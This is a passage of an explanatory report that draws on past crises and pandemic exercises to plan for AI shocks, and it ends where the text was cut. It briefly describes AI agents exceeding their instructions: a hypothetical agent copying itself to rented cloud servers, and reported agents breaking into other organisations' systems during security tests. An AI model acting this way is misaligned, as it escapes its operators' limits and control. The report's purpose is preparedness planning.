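# What the pandemic, the 2008 financial crisis and major cyber incidents teach about preparing for AI shocks

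## Three past crises and what an AI shock is

An AI shock is a sudden, large-scale harm or disruption in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems are the cause, the means or the failing part. No country has yet had one as large as a pandemic or a banking collapse, so planners study other kinds of crisis. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, draws on the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. Planners hope to learn from these cases what good preparedness consists of, meaning the powers, people, stocks and practised routines in place before a crisis begins.

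### The three crises

The first known cases of COVID-19, the disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2, appeared in China in December 2019. The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March and ended the emergency on 5 May 2023, according to its overview *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19) pandemic*. Countries reported 7.0 million deaths from the disease between 2020 and 2023. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates about three times as many excess deaths, 22.1 million. Excess deaths are deaths from all causes above the number that past trends would predict, so they include people who died because the pandemic disrupted other health care. They also include people who died of the virus without being tested, whom the reported figures miss, as WHO's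 *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* explains. The worst year was 2021, with 10.4 million excess deaths.

The financial crisis began with American home loans. Weinberg's *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath* describes how lenders in the early and mid-2000s offered "subprime" mortgages to people with poor credit or little money for a down payment, then repackaged the loans into securities. Average US home prices more than doubled between 1998 and 2006. When prices fell, investors could not tell who would bear the losses. McBride's *The U.S. Financial Crisis* gives a timeline of the crisis. New Century, the largest subprime lender, filed for bankruptcy in April 2007. On 9 August the French bank BNP Paribas announced that there was no longer a working market for the assets in three of its hedge funds. The investment bank Bear Stearns ran short of cash in March 2008,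 and JPMorgan Chase bought it with central bank support. On 15 September 2008 Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, filed for the largest bankruptcy in US history, and a day later the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, rescued the insurer AIG. Lehman's bankruptcy came seventeen months after New Century's, and credit markets seized up within days of it.

US output fell 4.3 percent from peak to trough and unemployment doubled from 5 to 10 percent, according to Rich's *The Great Recession*. About four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure by the time the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, reported. Estimates of the total loss depend heavily on what they include. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a loss of more than $2 trillion in global asset value. That can only be part of the total, because the net worth of US households and nonprofit organisations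 alone fell from about $69 trillion to $55 trillion.

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from computer to computer without a user's help, usually through a flaw in their software. A patch is a software update that closes a known security flaw, and it protects only the computers that have it installed.

WannaCry was a worm that carried ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for their release. On 12 May 2017 it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. A researcher activated a kill switch that evening. The attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, and Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $8 billion worldwide. NotPetya followed in June. The White House later attributed it to the Russian military,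 put the damage in the billions of dollars and called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, but the security firm ESET, cited in Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), estimated that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine.

These crises differ greatly in size. *Handling Pandemic-Scale Cyber Threats* (Shostack and Dykstra, 2024) reserves "pandemic-scale" for events that violate long-standing assumptions or that force every member of a large group to live or do business differently for a month or more. Shostack and Dykstra judge that no cyber threat has yet been comparable to COVID-19 and that ransomware in general falls below the threshold. WannaCry and NotPetya are therefore good evidence about how fast harm can travel through computers, but rather poor evidence about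 how a society copes with an emergency that lasts for years.

### Five kinds of AI shock

The word "sudden" in the definition matters. The UK's national risk register treats AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up over time, as Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out. A shock is the acute version, in which somebody has to decide something within hours, days or months. Wilkinson and colleagues sort such crises into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk, following the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025. A finer division is more useful for planning, since each of these five would land on a different set of responders:

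- An AI-enabled cyberattack. Criminals use a model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and to write a worm that exploits it before any patch exists.
- An AI-assisted biological attack. A small group uses a model's advice to engineer and release a pathogen, and patients overwhelm health systems in several countries.
- Agents acting outside their instructions. An agent, which is an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps by itself, copies itself to rented cloud computers although nobody told it to.
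- Failure of a widely shared model. A faulty update to one model halts the banks, hospitals and food distributors that had all built their services on it.
- Rapid economic displacement. Firms hand much of their office work to AI within a year, and people lose jobs faster than benefit systems and new employers can take them in.

A control incident is an event in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that break its operator's limits. Real crises may cross categories. For example, a cyberattack could set off a market panic, and Wilkinson and colleagues expect AI crises to cascade in this way.

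Mengesha and colleagues also study power concentration, which they rank among the four most severe classes of threat. An AI-assisted seizure of power would be a crisis, but lessons about emergency response apply poorly to it because they depend on a lawful government that is trying to help.

As of October 2026, agents acting outside their instructions have clear precedents. During the summer, the leading AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The break-ins are also precedents for the technique of AI-enabled cyberattack, though they had far less reach than WannaCry. An AI-assisted biological attack is still hypothetical, as is the simultaneous failure of many services through one shared AI model. The nearest parallel to such a failure of shared AI is the July 2024 outage of ordinary software at the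 security company CrowdStrike, which by one estimate hit 674,000 organisations (Shostack and Dykstra repeat the number without endorsing it). Rapid job displacement is also hypothetical, in that AI has not yet cut any country's employment as the recession cut America's in under two years. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI will eventually affect almost 40 percent of jobs, a figure Wilkinson and colleagues quote, but the estimate doesn't specify how fast that will happen or whether the people affected will lose their work.

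A developer's ability to respond to either kind of deliberate attack depends heavily on how it released the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw or change it for every customer at once. With an open-weight model, the parameters (the numbers produced by training that determine the model's behaviour) are public, so anyone can run a copy. The publisher can release a safer version but cannot recall the copies people already hold.

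Some early evidence suggests that governments are readier for some kinds of AI shock than for others. Mengesha and colleagues rated government capabilities, such as containing a deployed model, against a library of invented scenarios. They found that governments could rely partly on existing systems in biological and cyber scenarios, but mostly not in loss-of-control scenarios. The team treats these results as tentative because it had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and its members assigned the ratings themselves. Still, the pattern is unsurprising, since many countries have health and cyber agencies, which have had real emergencies to learn from.

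### What an analogy must show

Someone who proposes a measure for a new crisis because it worked in an old one is assuming that a particular feature of the old crisis made it work, and that the new crisis shares that feature. Rejecting a measure because it failed before relies on the same kind of assumptions. If the new crisis lacks the relevant feature, its general resemblance to the old one gives little reason to expect the same result.

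Influenza planning is the standard illustration. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and COVID-19 resembled the expected event in many ways, as a respiratory infection that spread around the world. Shostack and Dykstra recount that pandemic planners had assumed infectious people would show symptoms such as fever or a cough, so staff at airports and elsewhere could identify them quickly and slow the first wave. But people without symptoms also transmitted COVID-19, which undermined screening for symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues even say that this gap made the British response ineffective. That attributes a lot to one assumption. It explains why screening would fail, but a stock of hospital beds or a plan to vaccinate a whole population does not depend on whether carriers cough. Each lesson has to be tested separately, because a comparison can fail for one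 measure and hold for another.

The same test also weakens the comparison between pandemics and cyber incidents. Shostack and Dykstra want the United States to use lessons from COVID-19 to prepare for cyber emergencies, but they list several differences that limit how far those lessons apply. The world had about three months of warning as COVID-19 emerged, while a fast-moving attack on networked computers may give none. Lessons that rely on early warning would therefore need something to replace it. Other differences favour cyber defenders. The largest software makers already distribute patches routinely, and a wiped machine, unlike a person killed by disease, is often recoverable. When attackers wiped 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, its staff could reinstall the software.

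Identifying which feature of a past crisis explains its outcome can be harder than checking whether an AI shock would share that feature. For 2008, Wilkinson and colleagues list "clear causation" among the main elements of the crisis and the response to it. They argue that people understood well how financial trouble spreads, and so could diagnose it and coordinate rapidly. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission came to nearly the opposite view. It concluded that officials had no comprehensive plan for containment because they did not fully understand the risks and connections in the markets. The heads of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury publicly said that the trouble in subprime lending would stay contained. A month before Lehman failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what exposures the firm's derivatives contracts had created. The Commission's account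 deserves more weight here, since it investigated this one crisis in detail, while Wilkinson and colleagues say that theirs is not a comprehensive audit. The lesson for AI depends on which account is right. If officials succeeded because they understood the system, AI planners should worry that nobody understands theirs. But officials may have improvised without much understanding and still stopped the collapse, perhaps because of the powers and money they had at hand.

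The choice of cases can also mislead. COVID-19, 2008 and the attacks of 2017 are famous because they went badly. Someone who studies only disasters may mistake what they have in common, such as ignored warnings, for causes. The Commission lists many warning signs before 2008, including an explosion in risky lending and an unsustainable rise in house prices. Judging how well such signs predict a crisis would also require studying booms that showed them and ended without a crisis. Cyber security has some of the missing comparisons. Shostack and Dykstra liken the Slammer and Code Red worms and the Heartbleed and Log4Shell software flaws, all serious, to the forest fires and floods for which emergency services have well-rehearsed procedures. Such events get less attention from planners, but may show more about what works.

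Wilkinson and colleagues chose their three cases partly because the responses differed, labelling them interventionist (2008), networked (WannaCry) and improvised (COVID-19). But each style of response appears in only one case, so nobody can separate its effect from the effect of the kind of crisis.

A skewed set of cases can also distort preparation directly. In the 2000s, the US government used 15 national planning scenarios to work out which capabilities it needed. Twelve concerned terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was skewed toward terrorism too. Mengesha and colleagues suggest choosing a few yes-or-no dimensions in advance, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and then writing a scenario for every combination, so three dimensions give eight scenarios. They concede that the choice of dimensions introduces its own bias, but readers can at least see that bias.

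### The parts of a response

Lessons from past crises apply to particular measures, so it helps to divide crisis response into stages. China's Emergency Response Law uses four: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes these stages and notes that TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has recently adopted the same type of framework for AI emergencies.

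Preparedness starts with plans and exercises that test them. The cheapest kind of exercise is the tabletop, in which decision-makers talk through an invented crisis. Monitoring covers detecting harm and reporting it to the people who can act.

A crisis response can draw on surge capacity, the ability to multiply supplies, staff or output quickly when demand jumps, as it did for tests and masks in 2020. Emergency authority is the legal power to act in a crisis in ways not allowed in normal times. In finance it often goes with a backstop, a public promise to lend, guarantee or pay if private arrangements fail. Countries can also help each other, for example through a swap line, an agreement by which one central bank lends its currency to another in exchange for that bank's own currency. An export ban does the opposite. Containment means stopping a harm from spreading, as distinct from repairing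 the damage. How hard that is depends partly on common dependencies, the suppliers or components that many organisations rely on, so that one failure hits them together.

Recovery includes the inquiries and reforms that follow a crisis. They determine how much of what people learned is still in place when the next one comes.

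## Plans and exercises before the crisis

A crisis plan sets out who should do what in an emergency, and an exercise tests the plan against an invented emergency. In a tabletop exercise, participants only talk through their response. In a command-post or functional exercise, they work for several days from their usual desks or emergency centres, using the same telephones and email as in a real crisis. This costs more, but it exposes problems that people in a meeting can easily miss, such as two agencies each sending the White House its own account of events.

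An exercise makes a country better prepared only if several steps are completed in order. Organisers write a scenario that strains the plan, participants make decisions, and evaluators compare those decisions with what the plan required. The evaluators then report the gaps, someone with enough authority and money takes charge of closing each one, and a later exercise tests whether the fix works.

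Britain and the United States both held large exercises for an influenza pandemic in the years just before COVID-19. Both countries found serious weaknesses, many of which remained when COVID-19 arrived.

### Exercise Cygnus

Public Health England, then the national public health agency, ran Exercise Cygnus from 18 to 20 October 2016. According to its official report on the exercise, *Annex B* (2020), more than 950 people took part. They came from the Department of Health and 12 other government departments, the health services, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, six prisons, and eight local resilience forums, in which councils, police and other local services plan for emergencies.

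The scenario was an influenza that could infect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths, which was close to the worst case in government plans. It opened in week seven of the response, when the government had ordered a vaccine but had not yet received it. Participants arranged their own meetings as they would in a real pandemic, except for four simulated sessions of COBR, the committee that manages national emergencies. The Health Secretary chaired one of these sessions and the Minister for the Cabinet Office chaired another.

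Public Health England concluded that the country's command structures were a sound basis for a response, but that its plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. It listed 22 detailed lessons. The main problem was that nobody had an overview. The government's influenza strategy dated from 2011, came with at least eight other documents, and in places referred to plans or organisations that no longer existed. Some organisations had no written plan and relied on their staff's fading memories of the 2009 influenza pandemic. Others brought plans they had written only months earlier and had not trained anyone to use. Public Health England therefore proposed a "concept of operations", a single account of what each organisation does in a pandemic and how they work together.

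The exercise also revealed bottlenecks. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that social care could support so many people. Local groups relied heavily on a few specialists, for example in managing large numbers of deaths, who might be needed in several areas at once. One participant pointed out that agency staff had covered the areas taking part, but could not have given the whole country the same attention.

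Participants in Cygnus had to guess how the public would react, partly because the exercise had no rolling news coverage. When they discussed mass burials or which patients hospitals should turn away, they relied on technical information and often neglected how people might respond. Public Health England recommended research into the public's likely reactions and a review of which laws the government would need to relax in a severe pandemic.

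A subcommittee of the National Security Council commissioned a programme of work in February 2017, and Public Health England completed its report that July. During the pandemic, officials reviewed progress on the report's 22 lessons. Their review, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later published, found that eight were fully addressed, six were partly addressed and eight were still in progress.

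The concept of operations was among the unfinished work. Officials had left it until last because it was meant to tie the other plans together. They made it the priority for the following year, then paused it to work on Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal. So the country still had no concept of operations when COVID-19 arrived, although Public Health England had listed it first among its findings.

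Officials also assessed their own progress, sometimes generously. They marked the lessons on hospital surge and triage "complete" because the health service had written two internal briefing papers. Those papers were meant to support detailed guidance, which the health service was still writing in November 2019. Officials marked the lesson on staff absence complete too, although they had paused sharing a checklist they had drafted for businesses.

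The work after Cygnus produced some useful results. Officials drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill, which became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020. They also reviewed "sleeping" contracts, under which researchers would begin work when a pandemic started, and used one to study how well the government was communicating about COVID-19. Yellowhammer also helped, because departments practised moving staff to where they were most needed. But no comparable exercise tested these changes before 2020. Cygnus was a Tier 1 exercise, a national exercise in which ministers take part and COBR meets. NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* describes the 2025 exercise as the first of its kind in nearly a decade.

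### Crimson Contagion

The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, came much closer to the real pandemic. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran it from 13 to 16 August 2019, after two tabletop exercises and a seminar earlier that year. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), the participants included 19 federal departments and agencies, the White House National Security Council, 12 states, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, 74 local health departments or coalitions, 87 hospitals, and more than 100 private health organisations.

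In the scenario, tourists in China caught a new strain of H7N9 avian influenza and flew home with it. Doctors detected the first US case in Chicago. The exercise began 47 days later, after the WHO had declared a pandemic. The US stockpile of H7N9 vaccine did not match the new strain and could serve only as a first, priming dose. Forecasters in the scenario expected 110 million Americans to fall ill, 7.7 million to need hospital care and 586,000 to die.

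HHS tested whether it could lead the response properly and found that it could not. Federal plans made it the lead agency but gave it no means of assigning tasks to other departments or paying them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates help after hurricanes and floods, has a disaster fund for this, but the law did not define an influenza pandemic as a major disaster, so the money was probably unavailable. HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion in new funding as soon as anyone identified the virus, and would have to ask Congress for it. Any delay would push back the vaccine and let other countries buy up the available supplies.

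The United States also lacked the factories or raw materials to make almost all the supplies it would need, including vaccines, masks, needles and syringes, and HHS expected that imports would not fill the gap. Federal officials were unsure how they could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry in an emergency.

Other failures concerned information. HHS and FEMA ran separate information systems, which made it hard to maintain a shared picture of events. Both also sent briefings to the White House, and nobody knew which was official. States did not know which channels to use for reports or how to request supplies. Participants were confused when some states closed schools earlier than others. A few things did go well. For example, leaders could hold meetings remotely, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention got guidance to the public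 and to emergency workers.

In a covering message signed on 9 December 2019, Robert Kadlec, the head of preparedness at HHS, asked his partners to turn workable solutions into written policies and procedures. The finished report is dated January 2020, the month the WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency. HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reported that the administration had taken little action on many of the lessons.

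That criticism is partly unfair, given how little time there was. No department could have built a mask industry between August and January, and HHS could not give itself new money or authority over other departments. But creating a standard form for states to request supplies did not require an act of Congress. HHS also already knew about the central weakness. It had designed the exercises because the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks had shown that the country was poorly prepared for emergencies that FEMA does not lead.

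### The wrong pandemic

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its first report, on resilience and preparedness, in July 2024. It concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic, having planned for influenza at the expense of other diseases.

According to the UK Government's *Annex A*, Exercise Cygnus was not designed to consider other potential pandemics or to identify how to prevent widespread transmission. It started in week seven of the scenario, when the disease had already spread. Crimson Contagion started at almost the same point, 47 days after the first American case. Neither exercise let participants practise for the opening weeks, when a government decides whether to attempt containment, which was among the most important decisions for COVID-19.

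The choice of disease explains only some of what went wrong. Countries need masks, hospital staff, emergency funding and a clear division of labour in any severe respiratory pandemic, and the two exercises had found weaknesses in all of these. Officials could still adapt the British draft influenza law to a coronavirus, and the concept of operations would have been just as unfinished if the 2020 pandemic had been influenza. The Inquiry's recommendations address both problems. The headings in the UK Government's response to them include a better approach to risk assessment, which bears on the choice of scenario. They also include holding a regular UK-wide pandemic exercise and publishing the lessons from exercises, which would make it harder to leave weaknesses unfixed.

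Outsiders had viewed both countries much more favourably. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index, which ranked 195 countries by how well prepared they were for epidemics, put the United States first and the United Kingdom second. COVID-19 then killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, according to the UK Government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026), and the United States also had a very high death toll. Critics found that high-scoring countries had done no better than others on reported deaths, and concluded that the Index had not measured preparedness.

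Defenders of the Index replied that this comparison is biased against rich countries. Their populations are older, and COVID-19 was much more dangerous to old people. They also test more patients and record causes of death more completely, so a larger share of their COVID-19 deaths appears in the figures. Both points are sound. WHO's estimate of excess deaths is about three times the number of reported COVID-19 deaths, and a country that hardly tests will report few deaths however badly it copes. A fair test of the Index would have to use age-adjusted excess deaths.

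Even if such a test showed that high scores help on average, the Index would still have been a poor guide to these two countries. It was based on public information. Public Health England's report on Cygnus did not become public until 2020, and HHS restricted its report on Crimson Contagion to people who needed to know. When the ranking appeared, British officials had known for over two years that their plans could not cope with a severe pandemic, and American officials had just learned much the same from a four-day exercise. A country that keeps the results of failed exercises secret can look better prepared than it is, which is a good reason to follow the Inquiry's recommendation to publish them.

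### What Exercise Pegasus changed

Exercise Pegasus, Britain's next Tier 1 pandemic exercise after Cygnus, used a different disease and starting point. It involved every government department and thousands of participants. Its three core days, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of an outbreak, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament (2025). The disease was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or sudden paralysis. The organisers chose something unlike earlier pandemics so that participants could not simply repeat their response to COVID-19.

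The UK Government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), published on 25 March, incorporates the early findings and replaces the 2011 influenza strategy. It covers five routes of infection: respiratory, oral, blood or sexual, touch, and transmission by living carriers such as mosquitoes. It calls for flexible plans and a broad stock of equipment, skilled people and infrastructure that can be used against many diseases, instead of a detailed plan for one.

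In the UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, ministers promised a draft All Pandemic Hazards Bill, larger stocks of the chemicals and equipment used in testing, new services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, and a review of every department's pandemic plan. It is hard to tell how many of these measures came from Pegasus, because the government had already promised a new strategy in reply to the Inquiry and COVID-19 had already shown the need for mass testing. The government does link the exercise to its commitment to give decision-makers access to a wider range of scientific advisers.

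The government says that participants in Pegasus also tested the requirements of a draft response plan for respiratory pandemics, and that the final version will reflect the initial lessons. This passage is quoted in Trust the Evidence's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy*, a blog post critical of the government document it comes from.

The oldest gap remains, though. In July 2017, Public Health England asked for a clear account of who does what. The implementation part of the strategy, which the UK Government wrote for England, describes itself as a programme for rebuilding readiness and expressly leaves out operational detail, roles and responsibilities. Those belong in a separate response plan, which officials had not finished when the strategy was published.

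Publication has also been slow. A minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 that a final phase of the exercise, on recovery, would take place that summer and that a full report would follow in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On that timetable, the public will wait more than a year after the core exercise days to read the findings, though the government has a reason to wait, since the recovery phase is part of the exercise.

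### Rehearsing an AI shock

Exercises about AI are much newer. The largest published set comes from RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, which runs tabletop games on a platform called Infinite Potential. Most of the games concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Players face a plausible crisis and have to propose an immediate response and longer-term measures.

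A RAND report draws on 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026. Each game used one of five scenarios: two about energy, in Europe and on the Korean Peninsula, and three titled Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. The researchers collected the capabilities and playbooks that players thought they would need if the economy, public trust and technical control all began to fail.

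Another, RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, also covers 26 games, held between April 2025 and May 2026, on an economic crisis and on business and civil society. Both reports include the Business and Civil Society scenario, so some games may appear in each and the two totals should not be added. Groups of ten to 16 people played for two hours. The players included former officials, executives, civil-society leaders and AI policy experts from the United States, Europe and Asia. In nearly every game, they warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs faster than unemployment insurance or retraining could respond. They also noted that tax revenue depends heavily on income from work, so if AI replaced workers, revenue would shrink just as more people needed support. The report recommends monitoring the labour market in real time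 and authorising emergency spending in advance, to begin automatically when job losses pass a set threshold.

RAND ran seven more games between June 2025 and April 2026 on what it calls societal warfare. In the scenario, China first runs an information campaign that exploits Americans' anger about job losses and AI safety, and then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Participants played the president's most senior security advisers. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that they struggled to work out who was behind events soon enough for the answer to be useful, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart. They also found that state and local officials might have to act first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

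These games are useful for generating ideas and noticing conflicts between goals, but they are weak evidence of how a government would behave. The players in the societal warfare games included law students, academics and RAND's own staff, and the officials among them had left government. None of them would have to make the decisions in a real crisis or answer for the results. Agreement between the games is also weaker evidence than it seems, because groups given a scenario about mass job loss will naturally worry about mass job loss. A two-hour conversation cannot reveal whether an agency's telephone list is out of date, or whether its lawyers would approve an order. Crimson Contagion produced findings of that kind because the actual agencies tried to use their own procedures. In RAND's games, nobody is responsible for acting on what the players find.

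The Group of Seven (G7) leading economies may come closer to that. On 15 October 2026, their finance ministers and central bank governors, meeting in Bangkok, agreed to hold tabletop exercises on cyberattacks that use advanced AI. A Japanese finance ministry official, cited in The Straits Times' *G-7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyberattacks*, said the exercises would test existing protocols and that the authorities would use the results to revise their manuals. Private banks may join some of the exercises. The participants will therefore be people who would respond to a real attack, and they know in advance which documents they are supposed to improve. Cygnus also had those advantages, but the outcome still depended on whether anyone finished the revisions.

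Defence organisations already hold larger and more realistic cyber exercises, but these can leave AI out. About 1,800 people from 29 NATO members and five partner countries took part in the week-long Cyber Coalition 2026. Teams defended digital versions of their own countries' infrastructure against NATO hackers playing the enemy. A lead planner told The Irish Times (2026) that the exercise does not currently use AI, partly because of security and ethical concerns. A senior NATO official warned that AI could cut the time between finding a software flaw and exploiting it from years to hours or even minutes. If he is right, the teams are practising against slower attacks than they will face. That would be the same kind of mistake as practising only for influenza, although skills such as restoring a power grid would still be useful against a faster attack.

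AI developers are preparing too. Axios reported that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for an incident in which an AI system damages critical infrastructure such as banks, telecommunications, power or water. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* repeats the report and includes a statement from OpenAI confirming that its teams work through a range of possible scenarios in "preparedness exercises". The companies are also planning how to inform Congress after a major incident, since such an incident might lead lawmakers to try to slow or stop AI development.

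An AI developer can readily rehearse some parts of a response, such as withdrawing a model from its own servers. But a company rehearsing alone cannot find out whether a government agency would respond or have the authority to act. The companies also have a stake in how Congress reacts. Since the rehearsals are private, outsiders cannot judge whether they revealed problems or whether anyone fixed them.

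### Planning by capability

All these exercises depend on choosing a good scenario, and the experience of 2020 suggests that planners will often choose wrongly. Capability-based planning depends less on that choice. Planners take many different scenarios, ask what a government would need to do in each, and prioritize abilities that help in many of them. Mengesha and colleagues adapted the method to AI in the summer of 2026.

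The team began with four classes of threat: loss of control, power concentration, AI-assisted biological attack and AI-enabled cyberattack. For each class they chose three axes with two values each. The axes for cyberattacks are whether someone intends the harm, whether access to the AI capability is concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acts by itself or a human approves the decisive step. One scenario per combination should give each class eight. For cyberattacks, one of the eight would be a deliberate attack using a widely available model that acts without human approval. When more than one scenario fitted a combination, the team picked the more severe. The full design implies 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the number as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

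Next comes the list of capabilities. The team defines a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model or cutting off computing power. A rater takes one capability and one scenario and looks for the earliest moment at which the scenario calls for the capability, a well-meaning government would know that it should act, and the action could still reach its target. The rater then answers three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

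- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time, without having prepared?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it, because there is no realistic substitute?

The team then rates each measure on two three-point scales. Effectiveness is negligible, partial or major. Externalities, meaning the harm the measure itself does to others, are low, significant or severe. The team rates the two separately because a measure can work very well and still do great damage. It also grades each scenario's severity as national, globally catastrophic or existential (a threat to humanity's survival or future).

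Planners can then apply the decision rule that suits their aims, scoring each capability by the share of scenarios in which it meets the rule's conditions.

| Decision rule | Conditions a capability must meet in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, at least partly effective, externalities not severe |
| Decisive-only | Major effectiveness, externalities not severe |
| Do-no-harm | At least partly effective, low externalities |
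| Load-bearing | Necessary and at least partly effective |
| Worst-case | Necessary and at least partly effective, counting only existential scenarios |

Suppose an AI agent has copied itself to rented cloud computers, and a rater is considering whether the government should be able to cut off computing power. The rater might judge this measure applicable and necessary, with major effectiveness but significant externalities because hospitals and businesses use the same data centres. The measure would then pass the no-regret, decisive-only and load-bearing rules but fail do-no-harm. It would also fail the deployable gate if the rater thought that no government could improvise it in time. This gate is separate from the decision rules and is used to identify what a government has to build before a crisis.

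In the team's pilot, most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking. Mobilising institutions and joint international action ranked at or near the top, which would mean that governments could start on these before agreeing how much risk to accept. Coordination was useful in almost every scenario but rarely stopped a crisis by itself, and the decisive-only rule ranked it much lower. Under that rule, mobilising institutions met the conditions in only 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing a deployed model.

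The pilot also indicates how much governments would have to prepare. In loss-of-control scenarios, 62 percent of the combinations the team considered involved a capability that a government would need but could not improvise, compared with 36 percent for cyberattacks. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable, so a government with most of them might still fail.

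These numbers are still weak evidence because they rest on the team's own ratings of only 13 of its 65 capabilities. A wider panel of experts might disagree with those ratings, and rating the other 52 could eliminate the similarity between the rankings. The method also assumes a generally competent government, so it identifies the capabilities a country would need without assessing which ones any particular country has.

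Exercises could supply some of the missing evidence. Rating a capability "deployable" means guessing what officials could manage under pressure, and a functional exercise can test that guess by having them try. Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with two coordination steps they consider inexpensive: naming a lead institution for each class of AI crisis, and checking which contacts with developers, suppliers and allied regulators already work. But HHS was already the named lead when Crimson Contagion began, and it could not assign tasks to other departments or pay for their help. Naming a lead for AI crises would achieve little unless that institution also had those powers.

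## Detection, reporting and the cost of delay

A government can respond to a crisis only after somebody has noticed the harm, recognised what it is and told someone with the power to act. Each step takes time, and if the harm is growing, a short delay can matter more than almost anything the government does afterwards.

### How delay multiplies harm

Suppose a harm of size H doubles every T days. After t days it has grown to H × 2^(t/T). If the response could have come then but comes D days later, the harm has reached H × 2^((t + D)/T), so the delay has multiplied it by 2^(D/T).

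The starting size cancels out, so how many times the harm multiplies depends only on the ratio of the delay to the doubling time. A delay of one doubling time doubles the harm, and a delay of ten multiplies it by about a thousand. *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, a study of Spain's first wave of COVID-19, applies the same rule to epidemics, where delaying the whole response by one doubling time doubles infections, hospital admissions and deaths.

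For a virus that doubles every three days, a week's delay multiplies the harm by 2^(7/3), or about five. Computer worms can spread far faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm began infecting database servers on 25 January 2003 and doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take one second, during its first minute. That is about seven doublings, so a minute's delay multiplied the number of infected machines by about 130. Because growth is exponential, the one-second margin of error means the true multiple could be anywhere from 80 to 256.

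Growth like this slows as the worm runs out of new machines to infect. Slammer picked internet addresses at random and sent a copy of itself to each. At first, nearly every vulnerable machine it reached was uninfected, but later it increasingly hit machines it had already infected. If N machines are vulnerable and I of them are infected, the number of new infections per second is proportional to I × (1 − I/N). Infections therefore grow almost exactly exponentially while I is small compared with N, and the rate of new infections falls to zero as I approaches N.

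Moore and colleagues counted about 75,000 infected machines, which they considered a minimum. If the worm had kept doubling at its initial rate, it would have spread from one machine to that many in under two and a half minutes. But it clogged the networks it was using, so its growth slowed after about three minutes. It still infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and after that, further delay led to few new infections.

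Network operators responded quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many were filtering out Slammer's traffic, which was easy to recognise and used a channel that few essential services needed. This relieved the congestion but protected hardly any machines, because the worm had already reached almost all the vulnerable ones. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic. People could still have made a difference against Code Red, a 2001 worm that doubled every 37 minutes, since infections would have grown only about threefold during an hour's delay. Defenders had to act before Slammer appeared, for example by installing the patch that Microsoft had released about six months earlier.

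The formula also fails if growth changes before the response arrives, as when frightened people stay at home without being ordered to. It does not apply to a harm that isn't growing, such as a single theft of data, although delay may still matter for other reasons. And it measures only what a government gains by acting sooner. An official who waits a day may discover that the alarm was false and avoid, for example, needlessly closing every school in the country.

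### From Wuhan to the British lockdown

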